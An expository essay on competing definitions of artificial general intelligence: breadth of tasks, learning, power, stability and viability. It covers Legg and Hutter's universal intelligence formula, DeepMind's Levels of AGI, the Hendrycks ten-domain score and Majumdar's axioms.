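# Should artificial general intelligence be defined by the range of tasks a system can do? Breadth, power, stability and viability as criteria

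## What AGI definitions try to capture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that can do the wide range of things people can do, as opposed to systems that do one job well, such as playing chess. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, aim to build it. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) survey how companies and researchers use the term and point out that it has no agreed definition. Most definitions, however, count a system as AGI when it performs as well as humans across a wide enough range of tasks. Critics think the definition should instead depend on some other property, such as how efficiently a system learns, how much it can change in the world, whether its abilities last, or whether it can keep itself running.

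### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could destabilise relations between military powers. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that then required a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The idea therefore included a range of tasks from the start, and Gubrud based that range on what a country at war needs done. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026)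 quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more abstract than it was.

The term became popular by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (Burnell's group, which includes Legg, dates this to 2001.) The working title had been "Real AI", but Goertzel conceded in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI is real AI too. He also saw two problems with "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him an unfair label for a program like Deep Blue, which was very strong at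 chess. And the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

AGI came to be contrasted with narrow AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after years of single-task projects. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term appeared, took it as an insult to everyone else's research.

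Goertzel and Pennachin's own definition included both breadth and learning, which later writers treated as rival criteria. A system had to cope with many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and it had to learn to handle new kinds that it knew nothing about when it was built. It also needed some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control".

### Two company definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, restates its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but offers no new definition, so the charter's is still the one to use. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

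Both definitions compare a system with humans, specify a field of activity, and use the word "most". A system that beat every human at one valuable job, or at one cognitive task, would meet neither definition. Both define AGI mainly by breadth of performance compared with humans, and neither mentions how the system works inside or how it acquired its skills. OpenAI's version also requires the system to be "highly autonomous", which concerns how much supervision it needs rather than how many things it can do.

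The sets of tasks that AGI definitions cover differ more than they first appear to. A definition based on economically valuable work, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing, while one based on cognitive tasks leaves out at least the physical part of both. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

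The company definitions also don't specify which humans a system should be compared with. Fletcher and Khan observe that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or even humanity as a whole. "Outperform humans" is a much harder standard to meet if it refers to people who do the job for a living than if it refers to people picked at random.

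### Six properties and one example

A language model could pass expert examinations in forty subjects and still retain nothing between sessions, control nothing, and stop running when its operator stops paying for the computers. This roughly describes a model without a harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated attempts. People who argue about AGI conflate at least six properties, and such a model would have only some of them.

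| Property | Meaning | The examination model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do, given a task and the means to attempt it | Has it, for examination questions |
| Generality | The breadth of tasks over which a system is capable | Has it across subjects, in one format |
| Power | The changes a system brings about in the world, or is in a position to bring about | Lacks it |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance when inputs or conditions change, including when an opponent changes them | Unknown |
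| Stability | Abilities lasting over time and under stress | Has it only in part |
| Viability | The ability to stay, with no set end date, within the limits outside which a system stops functioning | Lacks it |

The first entry needs the qualification "for examination questions". In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein, a computer scientist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that passing the bar exam or the medical boards gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy real conditions. He was speaking of the models of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but higher exam scores alone do not supply the missing evidence about performance in those conditions. Examiners chose their questions to sort human candidates. A person who answers them well usually has many other skills that the exam does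 not test, but a machine that answers them well may not.

A system can be highly capable without being general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note that a scale from Google DeepMind places AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults but classes it as narrow. Generality also has several meanings. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of it in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the difference between performing many predefined tasks and being trainable for any task, and success on material absent from the training data. The examination model's forty subjects make it general in the first sense but don't establish whether it is general in the other two.

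A system's power depends on what it has access to as well as on what it can do. The examination model's answers may change a great deal in the world, but only if a reader acts on them. If the model were given the password to a company's bank account, it would become much more powerful without becoming more capable at any task. A payroll program that moves the wages of fifty thousand people every month is powerful in this sense, though it can do nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that a general technology transforms a society only if it also improves over time, spreads throughout the economy and gives rise to further inventions.

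Robustness and stability are the two properties that people most often confuse. An examiner could test the examination model's robustness by rewording the questions, adding a misleading sentence, or hiring somebody to trick it. The description includes no such test, so the model's robustness is listed as "unknown". Stability is about how long skills last. The model's trained skills last in a limited sense, because the operator loads the same weights (the numbers that training produced) every morning. But the model loses whatever a user teaches it on Monday by Tuesday, and how well its skills hold up under long, heavy use is also unknown.

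A system could have perfectly stable abilities and still not be viable. Suppose a donor leaves enough money to keep the examination model running for a century. The model would keep its skills all that time, but only because the endowment kept it running. It would not be viable, because it has no course of action that would keep it within its limits, such as earning money to pay for its computing or moving to another machine when the first one fails.

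### Five positions on what the word should name

The breadth position holds that a system is AGI when it performs at human level over a wide enough range of tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises one recent version, by Hendrycks and colleagues, as setting the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The learning position, which the computer scientist François Chollet set out in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, because enough training data can produce high performance on any known task. The power position holds that a system is AGI when it changes the world, or could, on the scale that the term leads people to expect. The stability position reserves the name for systems whose abilities last over time and hold up under stress. The viability position requires a system to be able to keep itself functioning indefinitely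 when its surroundings disturb it.

The examination model fairly clearly fails four of these positions. Its case is also weak on the learning position, because it may pick up a new skill within a session but retains nothing afterwards. Only the breadth position seems to count the model as AGI, and critics often argue as though it must.

A definition of AGI based on breadth can still exclude a model that retains nothing overnight. Burnell and colleagues, who favor breadth, divide human cognition into ten faculties, including learning and memory, and would test a system on every one. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage, and a model that retains nothing has such a weakness. OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy would probably exclude it as well. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to treat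 learning and lasting as further items on the list of things a system must be able to do, or as separate conditions that no list of tasks can express. Power and viability are much harder to include in such a list because they depend on a system's situation as well as its skills.

### How to judge a definition

A definition of a contested word can be better or worse, though not true or false in the way a measurement can. One way to test a definition is to apply it to cases nobody disputes. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any single person for at least a decade, and that Excel solves complex financial equations instantly, yet no one calls either of them AGI. A definition that included them would be a bad one. Setting aside the word "artificial", a definition also should not readily exclude an ordinary adult, the usual model of general intelligence.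 The charter's wording, on its more demanding reading, would do so, since no single human outperforms surgeons, electricians and translators at their own work.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because cognitive abilities trade off against each other. In her view, what makes young children fast, flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. Goertzel granted early on that no real-world intelligence is totally general, but argued that some are more general than others. That seems right, and it suggests that generality is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how general a system must be to count as AGI.

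A definition should also allow a test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that when researchers leave a goal underspecified, claims about it become impossible to refute and its measurements lose external validity, meaning that nobody can say whether they capture what they are supposed to. "Most economically valuable work" is underspecified in this way because "most" could be measured by number of occupations, hours or wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose money when he proposed a test for what he prefers to call transformative AI. As Fletcher and Khan report it, an AI agent passes for a given job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI, and the threshold for transformative AI is half of all jobs, weighted by money. People can check whether AI meets this threshold even if they dislike the weighting. Definitions based on power, stability or viability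 should be testable too, and viability may be the hardest to test because no one can watch a system forever.

The last consideration is how people use the definition. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, so the definition helps determine when that promise applies. The company's agreement with Microsoft has also attached commercial consequences to AGI. Lawmakers who write the term into a statute have to choose one meaning, because a regulation that fits all of them is "simply impossible", according to the computer scientist Pei Wang. Fletcher and Khan add that a company's choice of wording affects what outsiders measure and which problems the company can put off. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal and pursue several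 specific goals instead.

These uses require different definitions. An economist forecasting wages wants a definition based on work, and would see the model that passed forty examinations mainly as a sign of which jobs might change. An official worried about a system that nobody can switch off would learn little from those passes, and would first ask what the model controls and who pays for its electricity.

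## The case for defining AGI by breadth of tasks

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. People who define AGI by breadth judge whether a machine is generally intelligent by its results on many different tasks. They need a rule for combining those results into one judgement. Researchers have proposed a mathematical formula, a grid of levels and a battery of examinations, and these differ mainly in how much each task counts.

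### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any system, including dogs, flies and chatbots. (Legg had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.) An IQ scale was unsuitable because it ranks a person against other people, and machines might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter reviewed definitions from psychologists and other experts, summarized them as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed that summary mathematically.

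In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, it may be better to guess none or two, and a good player notices the bias after some rounds and changes the guess. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has to work them out from the rewards. The measure therefore includes the ability to learn.

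The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. The formula weights the agent's expected reward in each environment by 2 to the power of minus K and adds up the results, so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight.

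The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments count for more, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

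The averaging matters because a sensible choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes, and the questioner then shoots the player, as planned from the start. A dim player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. A single result is therefore weak evidence of intelligence compared with results over many environments.

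### A small calculation

Suppose only three environments exist: Button, Alternation and chess. In Button, the agent gets a reward for pressing the left of two buttons. In Alternation, a game from Legg and Hutter, it gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and real complexities would be far larger.

| Environment | Complexity K (bits) | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Simple learner's expected reward |
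|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Alternation | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The chess program's universal intelligence is 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0010, or about 0.0385. The learner's is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.0001, or about 0.2001, five times as high. The learner ranks higher because of the weights. A plain average of the three rewards would reverse the ranking, with 0.40 for the chess program and 0.37 for the learner. Perfect play at chess adds less than 0.001 to an agent's score, and the learner could gain as much by improving its result at Button from 0.6 to 0.604.

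Legg and Hutter come to the same conclusion about Deep Blue, which scores very well in one complex environment and poorly almost everywhere else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because nearly every environment has some regularity that such a program can use. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. At every step it considers how likely each computable environment is, given what has happened so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

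No one can calculate a real system's score either, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, though in practice they can check for only some kinds. If they defined it instead as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. By the same reasoning, researchers should define intelligence as an ideal and keep improving the tests for it. The comparison still applies, since a company that trains its model on questions like those in a well-known test is doing much the same as the person who constructs the sequence. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to derive a practical test from the formula,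 a task they call "not straightforward".

The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the language the programs are written in. Legg and Hutter point out that switching to another reasonable machine changes K by at most a small constant. But the weights are exponential in K, so a change of ten bits could alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

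People might not score well either. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might outscore a person. Their framework also assumes that the agent sits outside its environment, where nothing can damage it, which matters to those who define AGI by viability.

### Generality without a hidden quantity

A breadth definition can do without Occam's razor. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance over a task environment, which is a set of tasks with a probability on each. They write Q for those probabilities and f for the model's score at task t, from 0 to 1:

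$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

If Button, Alternation and chess have equal probabilities, this is the plain average, which puts the chess program slightly ahead of the learner. If the probabilities are proportional to Legg and Hutter's weights, the learner comes out ahead. The definition lets the evaluator choose Q, and people who would rather measure learning object that any choice of tasks can be gamed.

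Dhar and colleagues mainly want to show that nobody needs to assume a hidden quantity called intelligence. They call this assumption realism. It holds that a model does well at many tasks because it has some general capacity, and that its test scores are symptoms of that capacity. They also reject stability, their term for the assumption that a fixed set of test tasks will keep representing what matters. The term does not refer to whether a system's abilities last.

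The usual evidence for a hidden quantity comes from people. According to Scientific American, people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single underlying "g factor". Dhar and colleagues reply that the same pattern can arise because tasks make overlapping demands. Mental arithmetic and following spoken directions, for example, both require holding several items in mind, so someone who is good at that will do well at both. If overlap explains the correlation, adding a general intelligence explains nothing more. They argue that evaluators gain nothing by invoking intelligence, but they don't claim to have shown that it is unreal.

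They illustrate the point with three engineers, each designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three games, and it copes with them all. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every game, but finds that no such quantity fits the conflicting demands of the three sports. The example shows that an engineer can aim at breadth without believing in athletic intelligence. It is a weaker argument against fixed test sets, because the successful engineer knew about polo from the start and the resulting robot might still fail at tennis.

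Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably get higher ratings, and puzzle scores did not reliably match results on question answering, extracting information from text or coding. This is a reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of general ability. It doesn't show that no general ability exists, because the puzzles might measure it badly.

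They acknowledge that an average can hide where a model fails. Of two models with the same mean, one might fail at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore plot a model's success against task difficulty and measure how widely that success is spread, treating a narrow spread as a sign of generality. But the spread is informative only alongside a figure for how much a model can do. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, the spread is about 0.8 for the weaker model and 2.3 for the stronger one. By this measure, the weaker model is nearly three times as general.

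Their argument is useful in disputes about AGI because it requires anyone who thinks a model merely imitates intelligence to name a task that shows the difference. Evaluators can then add that task to the set. If no such task exists, the objection has no bearing on what the model can do. Dhar and colleagues also argue that specialised systems would not serve just as well, because they tend to be brittle and hard to maintain when the work changes. But their paper is about evaluation, and their formula produces a number without setting a threshold for AGI.

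### Levels of performance

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) graded systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they are narrow or general. Their performance levels run from no AI through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman, where a system outperforms everybody. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso narrow systems, level with the top one per cent of skilled adults. It lists Virtuoso general systems as "not yet achieved". According to the abstract Google published, the group hoped its levels would work like the levels of autonomous driving, giving people a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system that waits for instructions can still rank high for performance.

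The group judged systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Morris told Scientific American that there are "important scientific questions" about how language models produce their answers and whether the process resembles anything human, but that the group wanted to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening". A definition that required a particular process would also be hard to apply, since scientists would first have to agree on which process makes people intelligent.

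Morris and colleagues also judge a system by what it could do, whether or not it has been deployed. If AGI had to be in use, whether a system qualified would depend partly on regulators, prices and customers. A model would stop being AGI if a court order took it off the market, and a company could delay the label by keeping its best model in the laboratory.

On this scale a few chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, already qualified as "emerging AGI". The group judged them at least equal to an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills. AGI then comes in degrees, and a system can be a weak AGI just as a beginner is a weak chess player. The grid still separates narrow systems sharply from general ones, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use degrees of generality, which fits actual products better. A system that handles every legal task but nothing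 else would fall somewhere between narrow and general.

As Scientific American noted, Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks an evaluator should use, or how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one. A later Google DeepMind group, Burnell and colleagues, partly filled this gap with their ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

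Burnell and colleagues propose that an evaluator give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones that the system cannot have seen in training. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the evaluator reports the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to measure speed and temperament, such as willingness to take risks, but they leave both out of the profile because speed depends partly on hardware and temperament concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

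Burnell and colleagues do not fix a score at which a system becomes AGI. One of their sample profiles belongs to a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties, which is a demanding standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are somewhat correlated, so the real share must be higher, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. All the profiles shown belong to hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

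### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI*. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they specify using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this classification of human abilities from more than a century of test results by working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

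| Domain | Examples of what a grader checks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning a trip, judging what somebody else knows | 0% | 7% |
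| Working memory | Adding to a list and reversing it, following a film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing many ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
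| Speed | Reading fast, reacting to a stimulus, moving a pointer | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total rose by 30 points between the two models, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Scores for retrieval, speed and long-term storage did not change. The table would show any loss of more than a point in GPT-5's mathematics score, yet the model could not summarise the ending of a novel its user had shown it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia.

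They warn that workarounds can hide such gaps. Developers give a model a very long context (the text it can take in at once) so that it can re-read all the material each time instead of remembering it. This takes a lot of computation and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience. Developers also connect models to search tools, which reduce invented facts but don't let a model remember its own dealings with a user. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge how close AGI is.

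Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose has no fixed set of questions that a system could memorise. They describe the tasks and give sample questions, and anybody can then test a model by hand, using the best material available at the time. Rewording the questions shows whether the model has merely memorised the answers. Because the questions are not fixed, two graders may arrive at different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the theory supports the list of domains, but that evaluators must decide how to weight the domains, combine the scores and adapt human tests. It also notes that the definition does not settle whether performing when prompted is enough.

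Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system with a score of 90 per cent but no long-term storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the ten results alongside the total. Defenders of the stability position go further and object to equal weights and one-time testing. But the weights matter less to the definition than to the progress reports, because a system needs full marks in all ten domains to reach 100 per cent under any weights that count every domain. Different weights would change GPT-5's score of 57 per cent without making it AGI.

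Requiring full marks causes a different problem. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of the sample questions on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than their one-sentence definition suggests. A blind professor could not reach it, because visual processing is one of the ten domains.

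GPT-5's score of 57 per cent also dates from 2025, and the model has had successors since. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave only the two original scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* relies on those scores too. When Hendrycks and colleagues published them, they thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from several other milestones. They don't use profit as a criterion, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. They use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and say it could arrive before or after AGI.

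### The claim that AGI already exists

Some people who define AGI by breadth think it is already here. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares today's leading models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use by later standards, but it could be programmed for any kind of calculation. Its successors improved on everything except this generality. The essay argues that future models will likewise be much better than today's, but they won't be the first general ones.

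Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued for a similar conclusion in a comment in Nature in early 2026. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they think general intelligence needs both breadth, or abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those domains. It does not need perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual person has either and nobody thinks that people therefore lack general intelligence. It also does not need a humanlike design or superhuman ability. Chen says that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

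Chen and his co-authors propose to judge machines as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is the kind of conversation that passes a Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human by text alone. Other researchers at their university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think that leading language models have passed the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, since hardly any human has made such a discovery.

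Much of their case consists of answers to objections. They answer the objection that models invent facts by arguing that people have false memories and cognitive biases and still count as intelligent. They answer the objection that models have no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent. Hawking had grown up with a working body and may have needed one to become the thinker he was, but a definition based on breadth concerns what a system can do now, not how it gained those abilities.

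They argue that autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, though it does make careful design and shared governance more urgent. A model that solves any problem put to it but never starts anything on its own could therefore be AGI. OpenAI's charter implies that it could not, because it requires "highly autonomous systems". Legg and Hutter take a position between these two. They think intelligence can be observed only when an agent pursues a goal, but in their framework the goal comes from outside the agent, as a stream of rewards. Separating autonomy from intelligence seems right for describing ability, since an employee who waits for instructions may be as clever as one who doesn't. It is less useful for predicting what a system will do unsupervised.

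*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature comment, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone might agree that a language model shows general intelligence to some degree, as a ten-year-old child does, but reserve the name AGI for a system that meets the higher standard set by OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Hendrycks's group and Chen's group both define AGI by breadth, and they published within months of each other. But Chen's group concluded that AGI had arrived, while Hendrycks's put GPT-5 a little over halfway there. They disagree mainly about how much a missing faculty matters. According to the Hawking argument, intelligence doesn't require an ability if someone who lacks it is plainly intelligent. By the same reasoning, a model wouldn't need long-term memory storage, because a person with severe amnesia can still hold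 a conversation and solve a problem. Nor would it need sight or hearing. But few if any people lack all of these at once, so considering the faculties one at a time cannot show that a system without several of them is generally intelligent. Hendrycks's rule allows no gaps, which is too strict because it would exclude the amnesiac and the blind professor, while Chen's tiers of evidence set no limit on how many gaps a system may have.

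## Which tasks count, and the proposal to measure learning instead

Hendrycks's and Chen's groups disagree about how many gaps a general system may have. Both groups have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one matters before they can count gaps. Some critics of the breadth position think "general" has no definite meaning until somebody makes those choices.

### How weights change a ranking

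Suppose two systems, Alder and Birch, each do three kinds of work. The scores, from 0 to 1, and the weights are invented.

| Kind of work | Alder's score | Birch's score | Weight by hours worked | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and reports | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1/3 |
| Programming | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Scientific problems | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1/3 |

An economist might weight each kind of work by the hours people spend on it. Alder then averages 0.77 and Birch 0.66. A psychologist who sees no reason to rank one ability above another might weight them equally, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their ten domains. Alder then averages 0.60 and Birch 0.73. If the threshold for AGI were 0.70, only Alder would qualify under the economist's weights and only Birch under the psychologist's. If programming and science share the remaining weight equally, Alder scores higher whenever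 letters and reports carry more than about 54 per cent of the total.

Weights cannot reverse every ranking. If Birch were also better at letters and reports, it would come first under any weighting. The choice of weights matters when each system is better at something, as is usual among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's model first on the benchmarking company's general index, with a score of 59, although it had the best result in only four of the nine tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Carbon's lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as one point. On a separate index of programming agents, Opus 5.5 led by 62 to 59. Meta's Muse Wonder, nine points behind Carbon on the general index, beat it on a test of knowledge work. A law firm and a software company could reasonably disagree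 about which model is best.

### Majumdar's axioms

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turned this objection into a set of theorems. He starts from the definition of AGI as a system that can solve any problem. Without limits, "any problem" includes some that no program can solve, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. If somebody limits the problems to a solvable set, what counts as AGI depends entirely on which set they choose.

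He therefore holds that a system can be AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that weights those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as computing, memory and time. The system must also satisfy nine axioms.

| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set score on nearly all tasks, by weight |
| Adaptivity | Reach a set score on a task after limited practice at it |
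| Transfer | Do better on fresh tasks because of earlier ones |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it manages each alone, without an explosive rise in resources |
| Robustness | Lose little when somebody changes a task in permitted ways, such as rewording it |
| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each task |
| Tool use | Do better on average with tools than without |
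| Calibration | State a confidence that matches how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the rules that apply to a task |

The breadth axiom reads

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here τ is a task drawn from the distribution μ, and Π is the score of system A on that task within budget B. The threshold θ is the lowest acceptable score, and δ is the share of tasks, by weight, that the system may fail. If θ is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the system must score at least 0.7 on tasks that together carry at least 90 per cent of the weight in μ.

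The list covers several properties that rival definitions of AGI treat separately, including learning and robustness. But the tool-use axiom is unsuitable for a definition. It requires tools to improve performance by a fixed amount, so a system that already got full marks without them could not satisfy it and would not count as AGI.

### No AGI without a task distribution

Majumdar's central result is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. He proves this by taking a task the system does well and one it does badly, putting all the weight on one and then on the other, and setting the thresholds between the two scores. The proof is valid, but nobody proposes to define general intelligence by a single task, so it leaves open whether results ever differ between distributions that reasonable people would defend. The Alder and Birch example and the October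 rankings suggest that they do.

A related theorem shows that requiring good performance under every distribution, as a way to avoid choosing one, amounts to requiring good performance on every task. A system's lowest average score, over all possible weightings of a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task, because all the weight could be put on that task. A person who cannot swim would fail this requirement if the list included swimming.

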